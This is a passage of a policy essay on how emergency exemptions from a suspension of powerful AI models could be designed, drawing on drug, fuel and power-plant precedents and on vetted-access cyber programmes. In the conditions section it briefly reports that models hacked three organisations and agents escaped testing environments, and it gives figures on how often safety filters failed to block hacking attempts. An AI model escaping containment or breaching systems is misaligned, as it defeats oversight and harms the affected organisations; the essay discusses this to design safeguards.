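| US research pause, 2014 | Head of the funding agency | Parent department advises; White House receives notice | None | None required |
| US research suspension, 2025 | Agency head, but NIH took no requests | White House science office reviews exceptions | None | None required |
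| US research policy, 2026 | Funding agency | Independent body recommends | 90 days for the body, or 30 if expedited | Annual report on recommendations |
| Clean Air Act | President | Congress receives a report | None | Proclamation |
| AI Act, Article 46 | National authority | Other governments and the Commission can object | 15 days for objections; none for the first decision | None required |

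Whether intruders are in a hospital's network and whether a model would help remove them are technical questions, but how much risk to the public is acceptable in return is partly a political one. Fouchier made a similar point in 2014, predicting that whatever numbers the government's assessment produced, the outcome would be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere". Unlike a testing laboratory, a minister can answer to voters for that judgement. But the Colstrip records and the Commerce Department's handling of Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggest that ministers and their staff hear most from applicants who can reach them.

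One solution is for a technical body to publish its findings on the emergency, the alternatives and the risk, and for a named official to make the decision. The official could depart from the findings but would have to explain why in writing. The 2026 research policy comes close to this, but it does not require an agency to explain why it rejected a recommendation.

A second body slows a decision only if it must act before the permission takes effect. In 2014 a project passed through four levels of NIH in turn. If each level had taken two days, a researcher would have waited eight. Under Article 46 the applicant waits for one authority, and the others can object while the system is in use, but a mistaken permission stays in effect until somebody objects. That may be tolerable for hosted access, but both bodies should have to approve a request to publish weights in advance.

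The second body also guards against the decision-maker's own interests. NIH was granting exceptions for research it had chosen to fund. An authority that has imposed an AI suspension may instead lean toward refusing, because each exception invites doubts about whether the suspension was necessary. An official who wrongly grants access may also face public blame for an attack, whereas few people may ever hear of a wrongful refusal.

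### Deadlines and silence

The time available for a decision is the period in which the model would be useful, minus the time the applicant needs to apply and the developer needs to set up access. If attackers are already exploiting a software flaw, help is useful only within three days, and applying and setting up access take a day and a half, the decision-maker has a day and a half. The 30-day review in the 2026 research policy suits research projects, which last for years, but it would come too late even for an emergency in which help is useful for two weeks.

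A rule also has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the request is then refused by default, an official can reject it without giving a reason by leaving it unread. If it is approved by default, applicants gain from sending requests that are too complicated to assess in time. They also gain from applying when the office is overwhelmed, as it would be during a large attack, when hundreds of organisations might apply at once.

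Article 46 treats silence as approval only at the objection stage, after one authority has examined the case. A request that nobody has read has not had that check. If the first official misses the deadline, the request could go automatically to a second named official, who would have a shorter deadline. If that official does not answer either, the request would fail. Applicants would still be harmed by the delay, but the authority would have to disclose publicly that it had missed both deadlines.

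### Permission after the fact

In the most urgent cases, the user can act first and seek approval later, as police can under Article 46. Governors can do something similar with a pesticide in a crisis, once EPA has confirmed that it has no objection. Police may already have the system they want to use, but a hospital cannot use a suspended hosted model until the developer switches on its access, so the developer has to be willing to act before anyone has approved the request. In June 2026, Anthropic faced criminal penalties for any mistake, and few companies would take that risk for a stranger. An act-first rule would have to protect a developer that relied in good faith on a request from, say, a public health agency, even if the authority later refused it.

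A simple calculation shows when such a rule is worth having. Suppose a genuine applicant would prevent *h* illnesses on each day of provisional access, after allowing for the risk it adds, and a false one would cause *r*. If a fraction *q* of the applicants are genuine, provisional access does more good than harm when

*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *r*.

If *h* is 20 and *r* is 5, more than one applicant in five must be genuine. The length of the provisional period does not affect this result, because the benefits and harms both build up daily and both stop when the developer ends access. With published weights, misuse can continue after the emergency ends. If the emergency lasts ten days but misuse continues for a year, the condition becomes 200 × *q* > 1,825 × (1 − *q*), and more than nine in ten applicants must be genuine. The real values of *h* and *r* would be very uncertain, but acting first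 is much harder to justify for weights.

Article 46 requires police to discard their results if the authority later refuses permission. This is a sensible deterrent when the result is evidence against a suspect, but discarding a repair to a hospital's software would reopen the flaw. A rule for suspended models could instead require the user to stop using the model and have someone else check what it produced. Anyone who made a false claim could lose the right to act before getting permission in future.

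### Appeals

An applicant who appeals a refusal needs an answer almost as quickly as the first time, and courts rarely work at that speed. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* reports a September 2026 ruling against an energy order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open since May 2025. The 2025 order on virus research states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a researcher could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

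Applicants could appeal, with any new evidence, to an official who had no part in the first decision and who would face the same deadline. Courts could later settle what the rule means for future applicants, as the European Court of Justice did with banned seed treatments. The original emergency would be over by then, so judges would need the power to decide a case even if the applicant no longer needed the model.

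People whom an exemption might harm also need a way to challenge it, but they usually can't do so themselves because they don't know they are at risk. Article 46 lets other governments and the Commission object instead, since they have no stake in the applicant's success. For a suspended AI model, the body that tested it could have a similar right to object within a few days.

Nobody can challenge a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. But publishing the reasons in full could be dangerous, because naming a hospital with intruders in its network would attract more intruders. The decision-maker could publish its reasoning and the conditions it applied immediately, and add the hospital's name once the network was secure.

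## Who gets the model and on what conditions

A decision-maker can keep an exemption small by limiting who uses the model, what for, and for how long. If every user adds the same small risk on each day of access, ten users over 14 days add 140 user-days of risk, while 1,000 users over a 90-day suspension add 90,000, about 640 times as much. Real users differ, and one of the ten could leak a password almost immediately, but few other steps could cut the risk this much within a day.

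American medicine has long used limits of this kind. Through *expanded access*, also called compassionate use, patients can take a drug still in clinical trials. Unlike an Emergency Use Authorization, expanded access can begin with one patient and needs no official declaration.

### From one patient to many

Under FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), the main purpose of expanded access must be to diagnose, monitor or treat a patient, not to study the drug. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials that could lead to approval. FDA also asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. The table totals the requests for drugs and biological products in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use)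 Submission Data* for fiscal years 2019 to 2023.

| Size of request | What FDA needs beyond the general conditions | Requests | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, emergency | Doctor's judgement that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease | 11,969 | 99.7% |
| One patient, no emergency | The same | 6,460 | 98.1% |
| Mid-sized group | Enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about that size, and some sign that the drug could work | 237 | 88.6% |
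| Wide treatment use | A controlled trial under way, or finished trials and a company seeking approval | 113 | 91.2% |

The patient's doctor first asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, it can let FDA consult the confidential data it has already filed, and the doctor completes a form that takes about 45 minutes. The doctor also obtains the patient's consent, supervises the treatment, keeps records and reports harmful effects. An ethics board must approve the plan before treatment starts, though the chair alone can approve treatment for a single patient. A new application takes effect after 30 days unless FDA agrees sooner.

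In an emergency, a doctor can phone FDA and start treatment with an investigational drug as soon as the agency agrees. The doctor then has five working days to notify the ethics board and 15 to send FDA the written application. If the same hospital needs the drug for another emergency, its board should normally approve that use beforehand, which makes it harder to use the emergency process for routine access. But FDA does not intend to refuse the second patient just because the board had no time to meet. According to Poddar's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, FDA must receive a written summary of the results, including any harm, when treatment ends.

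FDA usually grants emergency requests immediately and took a median of four days to decide on the others, according to 2016 testimony by Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, quoted in FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). More than half of the emergency requests in the table went to FDA's centre for biological products in fiscal year 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, but FDA also approved more than 99% of the rest.

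The high approval rate overstates patients' chances of getting a drug, because FDA sees only the requests that a company has already accepted. Lurie told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than FDA to refuse. FDA's review is still useful because, as medical ethicist Alison Bateman-House points out, FDA knows confidential results from other patients and can require changes to a treatment plan before approving it.

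Exemptions from an AI suspension could use similar size categories. A single hospital with intruders in its network resembles the single patient, and a group of hospitals under the same attack resembles the mid-sized group. Giving every power and water company access would be close to a general release, so the decision-maker could reserve it for models that have nearly finished full review. According to LegalFix's *Intermediate-size patient populations*, FDA can ask a company to combine many individual requests for the same use into one programme. In a large attack, a decision-maker could do the same instead of reading hundreds of nearly identical applications.

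Companies must also publish a contact, a procedure, their criteria and how soon they expect to acknowledge a request. Developers could easily do this on the first day of a suspension.

### Removing the regulator

The U.S. *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) lets some patients get an unapproved drug without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this and cannot take payment from the manufacturer for doing so. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first small test in people, and still be in active development.

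The company can refuse to supply the drug, and the Act shields it from lawsuits either way. The Act also shields doctors unless they act recklessly, with gross negligence or with intent to harm. FDA generally cannot count a patient's bad outcome against the drug when it considers approval, unless it finds that the outcome is critical to judging safety.

Even with these protections, companies have supplied few drugs this way. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Companies must tell FDA how many patients they treated, but FDA publishes only the number of drugs. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence. FactCheck.org cites a survey of 238 cancer doctors in which 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried Right to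 Try. The survey suggests more interest than FDA's count does, although it measured attempts, not treatments.

Critics conclude that the law addressed the wrong problem, because FDA was already approving nearly every request. Bateman-House adds that a large company seeking FDA's approval has little reason to go around the agency. Some supporters agree that the law has had little effect. Singer (2026), in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, writes that patients can rarely use the right because of cost, fear of lawsuits and FDA's continuing power over final approval. He would replace the agency's veto with independent bodies that certify drugs and leave the choice to patients.

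Singer also told FactCheck.org that the campaign made expanded access better known and pushed FDA to simplify its form. The first claim is plausible, and Bateman-House agrees with it. FDA's guidance on the short form dates from June 2016, before the federal law passed, so that law cannot have caused the change, though the earlier campaign for state laws might have.

A right to try suspended AI models would probably be used more often than the right to try unapproved drugs. Treating an extra patient costs a drug company money, and a bad reaction could complicate approval, whereas an extra customer brings an AI developer revenue. If a suspension let developers and users agree on exemptions between themselves, many developers would probably take part. Singer's best argument, that patients should be free to accept risks to themselves, doesn't cover a model that someone could use to attack other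 people.

### Vetted defenders

AI developers have already limited strong models to chosen users, though as a release policy rather than as an exception to a suspension. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

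In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The combined programme has three tiers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test, and its review can take weeks. Specialized Access, for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. A hospital with intruders in its network would fit Defense Access, but a few days may be too long to wait if it needs help within three days.

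Most of the results are Anthropic's own figures. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in a month. Anthropic's scans of open-source software are better evidence, because independent security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

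By October, the total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified flaws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the figure came from 33 organisations and that Anthropic had counted more than 9,300 patches so far. Including the 5,500 flaws from Anthropic's own scans, that is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws, although one patch can fix several. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger, but nobody outside the company can check that estimate.

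In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June to the lack of detail, complaining that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but he gave no comparison, and Mozilla's experience is evidence against his claim. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in September. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had been fixed.

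Anthropic's explanation is that people cannot repair software as fast as the model finds flaws. Some volunteers who maintain open-source programs asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The explanation is believable, and it matters for exemptions because an applicant that already has more known flaws than it can fix would gain little from a model that finds more, unless it wants the model to write the repairs.

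OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is designed to admit many more people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and would include a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. With the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI still blocked requests that could cause real-world harm, even from approved users. The enrolment figures are OpenAI's plans and don't measure how many attacks the programme has prevented.

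### Conditions and their weak points

An authority should not rely on a developer's own policy to set the conditions of an exemption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear reason. The scores cover only the written policies, so they don't show how the companies behave, but a vague promise is hard to enforce. A condition should be something an inspector can check, such as a deadline in minutes for cutting off a user.

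*Identity checks* keep out impostors and stop access from spreading to an approved hospital's contractors. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic verifies the organisation and requires a login method that resists phishing, according to Punto Informatico. These checks are weakest when the applicant is already under attack, because intruders in a hospital's network might take over the account of the engineer using the model to remove them. The engineer should therefore work from a separate, clean computer.

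*Logging* can reveal misuse by someone who passed the identity check. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain data for this purpose, but Help Net Security reports that some organisations can take part with no data retention until a new storage system is ready. A hospital might want the same concession because its logs could contain patients' records. It would be safer to let the hospital hold the logs and give the authority a right to inspect them. Logs are also of little use if nobody reads them until a week after the attack.

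*Limiting use to the stated purpose* stops a hospital from keeping the model for routine programming and a defender from using it for attacks. Filters can enforce part of this. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. The ordinary filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access filters blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access filters blocked none, and 34 succeeded, so that tier relied on the user's honesty to keep to the stated purpose. No filter can determine from a request alone whether a system's owner agreed to the test.

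*Incident reports* cover harm that doesn't appear in logs, such as a repair that crashes a hospital's equipment. The recipient may fear losing access if it reports an incident, and the developer may fear that its model will fail full review. The Right to Try Act reduced the second fear for drug makers by limiting how FDA can use bad outcomes, but FDA lost much of what it could have learned from them. An authority could instead punish hiding an incident more severely than the incident itself.

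*Secure hosting* keeps the model on computers the developer controls, so that nobody can copy it. It must also stop the model from getting into systems it isn't authorised to use. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that agents had escaped from testing environments. A model that helps to defend a hospital needs a connection to the hospital's network, and the developer should limit that connection to the systems under repair.

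*A tested means of withdrawal* lets the developer end access when the emergency is over or something goes wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic could shut off access for everyone but not for foreign nationals alone. A developer should therefore rehearse cutting off a single user before that user gets access, including any access through a cloud company. Officials may still hesitate to withdraw the model if a hospital depends on it, so the hospital should show in advance how it would operate without it. Withdrawal also doesn't remove what the model has already produced, including any working attack code.

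### Why published weights escape these conditions

A drug company keeps some control over an unapproved drug because patients use it up. A hospital that receives ten doses cannot make more, and the company can stop supplying it. Model weights are not used up, and anyone who has a copy can make more at almost no cost.

If a developer publishes weights, it can check the identity of the first person to download them but not of anyone who gets a copy later. It has no logs of how people use the model, and users can remove the built-in filters. People will still have the model after a 14-day permission ends. Incident reports might still help officials warn the public, but the developer cannot cut off the person responsible. A licence can forbid misuse, though it mostly deters people who can be found and sued.

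Giving the weights privately to one recipient, such as a military network with no outside connection, is less risky than publishing them. The recipient can promise to delete its copy afterwards, but an inspector can confirm only that the file is gone from a particular computer, not that nobody copied it. The authority should therefore grant such access only if it would accept the recipient keeping the model permanently.

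### The advantage for those chosen

Organisations left out of a restricted release can reasonably complain that their rivals get better protection and a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

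Governments have the same complaint. Business Standard reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that the agency would get it, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The US restrictions in June caused part of the delay. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, and British officials told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to ITPro.

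One reply is that the benefits spread beyond the organisations that get the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the members it added in June, an attack on that member alone could affect more than 100 million people, and everyone who uses Firefox gains from Mozilla's repairs. This is a good argument for giving the model to people who maintain shared software, but a weaker one for a bank that secures only its own systems, and weaker still for a security company that uses the model to improve a product it sells.

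OpenAI avoids choosing who gets access. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* quotes its argument that it isn't practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Automatic checks could admit anyone who meets a common standard. That is fairer than a list of partners, although people with a documented career in security will pass more easily than a small clinic's only technician. But during a suspension, admitting every legitimate defender would bring the exemption close to a general release.

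An emergency exemption is easier to defend if officials choose recipients by need. A hospital gets the model because intruders are in its network, and a rival hospital in the same position would get it too. For this to hold in practice, the criteria must be public and someone without a stake in the outcome must apply them. In 2015, Johnson & Johnson set up a bioethics panel, led by an outside ethicist, to develop its policy on unapproved drugs. An AI developer could set up a similar panel for the requests it has to screen.

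Conditions on an exemption can also remove some of the advantage it gives. Even the Right to Try Act keeps FDA's rules against promoting an unapproved drug and against charging more than the direct cost of supplying it. Similar rules for a suspended model would stop a developer from advertising its exemption and give it less reason to encourage doubtful claims. The authority could also require recipients to share any repair that other organisations need, so that a hospital without access to the model, in the same country or another, could fix the same flaw.

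## When an exemption ends and whether it can be renewed

A 14-day exemption can outlast a 90-day suspension if officials keep renewing it. Two American energy laws set short limits on each emergency permission but don't limit how many can be issued in a row.

### Gasoline, 20 days at a time

E15 is gasoline blended with 15% ethanol. The Clean Air Act normally restricts its sale in summer to prevent smog, but EPA can waive the restriction during a fuel shortage. EPA's *National Fuel Waiver to Create Single National Gasoline Pool* (2026) lists the conditions. "Extreme and unusual" circumstances must be preventing consumers from getting an adequate supply, and suppliers must not have been able to foresee those circumstances or avoid them by prudent planning. The waiver must also serve the public interest and cover the smallest area necessary.

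EPA's first 2026 waiver for summer sales of higher-ethanol gas ran from May 1 to May 20, the longest period the law allows (Roll Call, *EPA issues summer waiver for higher ethanol gas*, 2026). EPA then kept issuing new ones. The waiver in its July 30 letter took effect on August 9, 100 days after the first began, which fits five earlier 20-day waivers running back to back. EPA has used emergency waivers to allow these summer sales every year since 2022 (Heller, *EPA hands biofuels industry small win with E15 waiver*, 2026).

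In 2026, Iranian attacks on tankers seriously disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and in late July American gasoline stocks were 6.1% below their five-year average. But EPA also relied on a loss of refining capacity since 2020, which suppliers had known about for years. Although the strait had reopened by the time of the July letter, EPA announced that it intended to keep renewing the exemption until the shortage ended, and cited a forecast that most of the lost oil production would not return before early 2027.

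The ethanol industry wants permanent permission to sell E15 in summer, but a bill that would grant it has stalled in Congress. The waivers give the industry much of what it wants without a vote. Texas Farm Bureau's *EPA announces emergency waiver for summer E15 fuel sales* reports that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins welcomed the 2026 waiver as good for farmers as well as drivers, although helping farmers is not one of the legal conditions for a waiver. The waivers also grew in scope. In August, EPA's *Emergency Fuel Waiver to Unleash Hundreds of Thousands of Gasoline Barrels* (2026) described a further waiver, for ordinary gasoline with 10% ethanol, as "effectively ending the summer-blend gasoline requirement early".

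### A power plant, 90 days at a time

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run during a war or an emergency. The U.S. Code's *Interconnection and coordination of facilities; emergencies; transmission to foreign countries* defines an emergency loosely, as a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it as often as he considers necessary. For each renewal, he must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental interest at stake, and either adopt the conditions it asks for or explain publicly why he left one out.

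Most emergencies under this power have been short. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 since 2000, 23 of them due to weather. One order during a 2023 Texas heat wave covered four hours on each of two days. Two coal-fired units in Virginia ran under renewed orders from June 2017 to March 2019, but only while a utility finished a transmission project, so it was clear what would end the emergency.

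The emergency orders for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan have no such end in sight. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available for 90 days, and he has since issued six more orders. The latest expires on February 12, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Six other plants have had similar orders. The law firm Benesch, in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), counts more than 40 orders and extensions delaying retirements since May 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the grid operators do not appear to have asked for the orders.

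The official reason changed as the orders continued. Wright first relied on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, that the region faced an elevated risk of shortfalls in summer 2025. Later orders described an emergency that would probably last for years. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) objects that NERC lowered the region's risk to "normal" for summer 2026 without counting on the plants the orders had kept open.

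The Department of Energy defends its sixth order for Campbell, *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), by citing another NERC report that puts the region at high risk over the next five years, because demand from data centres is growing while older plants close. The order also cites a winter storm in January 2026, when the grid operator declared an emergency. These are good reasons to worry about the region's electricity supply, but a risk over five years leaves time for ordinary planning.

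Two other arguments in the same order could support renewing almost anything. First, the department treats Campbell's output of about 1.4 million megawatt-hours in the first five months of 2026 as evidence that the plant is vital. That is about 28% of what the plant could have produced, but even a much higher figure would show only that it ran, not that homes would have lost power without it. Second, the department argues that the plant must run continuously for as long as a shortage seems likely, because a closed coal plant may lose its staff, contracts and permits and so be hard to restart.

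Michigan's Attorney General put the additional cost of keeping the plant open at $295 million by September 2026, according to Michigan Public's *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (2026), and Consumers Energy wants to recover it from customers. Environmental groups told CBS News there was no evidence that the plant had ever prevented an outage (*Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*).

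### What the court decided

Michigan and its allies won in September 2026. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit limited the emergency power to a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department rather than by the states. State regulators and the grid operator had already approved the closure after finding that replacement sources would more than cover the loss.

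Under the ruling, an emergency can be foreseeable and still years away. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the judges gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that would cause a serious outage in three years unless somebody acted now. This could qualify as an emergency if the state would not act in time. A "mere possibility" of a shortfall, with no details of its size, timing or likelihood, would not qualify. The department's fallback argument, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, was weaker still, because states deal with such risks through routine planning.

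The court set aside only the first Campbell order, more than a year after it had expired, and the plant was by then on its sixth. The department asked the full court to rehear the case, and the department issued a seventh order in November. A group of states led by West Virginia supported the department, arguing that the ruling had limited its powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court refused to reconsider on December 4 (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The department could still go to the Supreme Court.

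If an exemption is renewed every 90 days, a government can lose a court case over one exemption while relying on a later one. The rule therefore has to include a limit on renewals from the start.

### How users come to depend on an exemption

The Campbell orders also made the plant harder to replace. The judges warned that an emergency order keeps a plant running outside the normal market and distorts the prices that would otherwise attract investment in new capacity. Investors then have less reason to build a replacement, and the lack of one becomes a reason to renew the order.

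The same problem arises with medicines, where it affects patients instead of power stations. American pharmacies can mix, or "compound", medicines for patients, but they generally cannot copy a drug that is commercially available. The restriction eases while the FDA lists the drug as in shortage. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, went on the list in 2022, and tirzepatide, a rival drug, soon followed. Online clinics began selling copies to many people, usually for much less than the price of the originals.

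This exemption had no expiry date. It lasted until FDA declared the shortage over, so officials had to withdraw it from people who were still using it. When FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in October 2024, a trade group for compounding companies sued within days. FDA agreed to reconsider, and companies kept making copies until the agency confirmed its decision in December. FDA declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025 and gave pharmacies 60 days to stop making copies and larger compounding facilities 90 days. A federal judge in Texas refused to block either decision.

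In summer 2025, after both grace periods had ended, Wegovy's manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, estimated that about a million Americans were still taking compounded versions. The company had an interest in a high figure, but the market clearly still existed. Some sellers had switched to doses or mixtures they described as personalised, relying on the ordinary rule that lets pharmacies adapt a drug to a patient's needs. A regulator that closes one exception therefore has to watch for sellers moving to another.

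A grace period is easier on users than a sudden stop. Patients had time to see a doctor and switch to an approved product, although some could not afford one. A grace period also gives companies time to sue and to sign up more customers before the deadline. FDA could have reduced late sign-ups by barring new patients while letting existing ones finish their treatment.

### Making exempt sellers apply for approval

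In February 2022 Abbott, a large manufacturer of infant formula, closed a factory in Michigan over contamination concerns, and shops ran short of formula. In May the FDA announced that it would let foreign companies sell formula that had not met all the usual American requirements if they submitted information on its safety and nutrition. The permission was due to end in November.

FDA then let importers keep selling into 2025 if they committed to meeting the ordinary requirements and worked toward them in the meantime. The others had to leave the market. This spared parents the sudden withdrawal of a formula that suited their baby, and it kept companies from relying on the shortage indefinitely. The drawback was that a permission meant for a few months lasted about three years. But the extra time led to a decision on the product itself, which the E15 waivers and the Campbell orders never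 did.

| Exemption | How long each permission lasts | Limit on repeats | Duty to seek ordinary approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| E15 waivers | Up to 20 days | None | None |
| Section 202(c) orders | Up to 90 days if they may conflict with environmental law | None | None |
| Copies of weight-loss drugs | Until FDA declares the shortage over | No renewal needed | None |
| Imported infant formula | Until a fixed date, later extended | Extension only for companies seeking approval | Yes |

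### Five ways to stop an exemption becoming permanent

*Automatic expiry* means that nobody has to decide to end the permission. The drug-shortage exception did not expire automatically, and FDA had to defend its decision in court. But expiry achieves little if renewal is routine. A hospital that gets a 14-day exemption on the first day of a 90-day suspension needs six renewals to keep the model until the end. If officials approve each request with a probability of 0.9, the hospital has a 53% chance of getting all six, compared with less than 2% if the probability is 0.5. At the rate at which EPA approved long-running pesticide exemptions in 1990, the chance would be 91%.

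*A limit on renewals* works even if officials grant renewals freely. With a limit of two, the hospital would have the model for at most 42 days. But a limit that applied only to renewals would not have covered EPA's E15 plan, which EPA described as issuing "new waivers effectively extending (renewing)" the old ones. An AI rule should therefore count every permission for the same model and the same underlying problem, whatever officials call it and whether the hospital or its parent company applies.

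A fixed limit will sometimes end access during a real emergency, such as an epidemic that lasts longer than 42 days. By then the epidemic is a known condition that the suspension itself should provide for, and whoever imposed the suspension can change it openly, for example by excluding named public health agencies from it. Similarly, Congress should decide whether E15 can be sold every summer, but the yearly waivers let it avoid the question.

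*A heavier burden of proof* makes sense because a second application should come with better evidence than the first. After two weeks, the hospital can show what the model found, what its staff repaired and what remains to be done. It should also have to explain why a released model cannot finish the work. Heavy use alone should be weak evidence, as with Campbell's output, because staff will naturally use the strongest tool they have. EPA instead lightened the burden for pesticides when it let applicants certify that the previous year's emergency continued.

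A renewal should also be based on the original emergency. If the hospital has removed the intruders and now wants the model to guard against future attacks, it is making a new and weaker request. Under a similar rule, the department in the Campbell case would have had to justify the five-year shortfall as a separate emergency from the summer shortfall it first cited.

*A different decision-maker* would help because an official who granted a permission may seem to admit a mistake by refusing to renew it. Wright's department issued all seven Campbell orders. Two bills in Congress would restrict the department's discretion but still let it decide on renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service. One would allow orders delaying a plant's retirement only at the grid operator's request and require the department to consider the cost to customers before extending one. The other would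 limit the power to existing emergencies or ones that will occur within six months, and apply the 90-day limit to every order.

A second official needs time to read the file, so a hospital with a 14-day exemption might have to request renewal by the tenth day. If nobody answers by the fourteenth, access should end. The department's argument about restarting a coal plant does not apply to a hosted model, because the developer can restore access quickly if the hospital's account and connection are still in place. A mistaken lapse could still do serious harm during an attack, so the second official should be on call.

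*A duty to enter full review* would require the developer to submit the model for ordinary review as a condition of the exemption, as FDA required of the formula importers that wanted to stay in the market. The review could then settle whether the model should be available outside the emergency. However, the hospital needs the exemption but the developer controls the application. A developer might refuse to help if the review is expensive, or volunteer too eagerly if an emergency moves its model up the queue. The authority could avoid the second problem by keeping the model's place in the queue unchanged.

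A review should be required only for renewals. Requiring one for the first 14 days would delay help for little benefit, since most of that period would pass before the review had properly begun. A review under way should not automatically extend the exemption, because a developer could then prolong access by answering the reviewers' questions slowly.

No single safeguard is enough, but a limit on renewals is the most important because it does not depend on the judgement of officials under pressure to say yes. Automatic expiry comes next, since an exemption with no end date never comes up for renewal. The higher burden of proof and the new decision-maker improve the renewal decisions that officials still have to make. Full review matters most for needs that will outlast the emergency.

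### When a model is built into a customer's systems

A hospital can become dependent on a model much faster than a region becomes dependent on a power plant. Within weeks, its engineers could connect the model to their monitoring software, write procedures around it and stop using the tool it replaced. Removing the model would then create a new security problem, which the hospital could honestly cite in its request for renewal.

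The conditions of the exemption can prevent some of this. The hospital could keep its old tool running alongside the model, and use the model through a separate connection that staff can remove without rewriting other software. Before asking for a renewal, the hospital could work for a few hours without the model and report what went wrong. The developer should not be allowed to move the hospital's routine work onto the exempted model, even free of charge.

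When the authority grants the exemption, it should also plan how the exemption will end. If the hospital needs three days to change over, those days should fall within the 14, so that a grace period does not become an automatic extension. Under EPA's fuel waivers, gasoline that a producer has certified before a waiver expires can stay on sale until it runs out, but no more can enter the market on those terms. Similarly, the hospital could keep repairs that the model had already written, once somebody had checked them, but it would have to stop sending the model new requests.

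### When the suspension itself has no clear end

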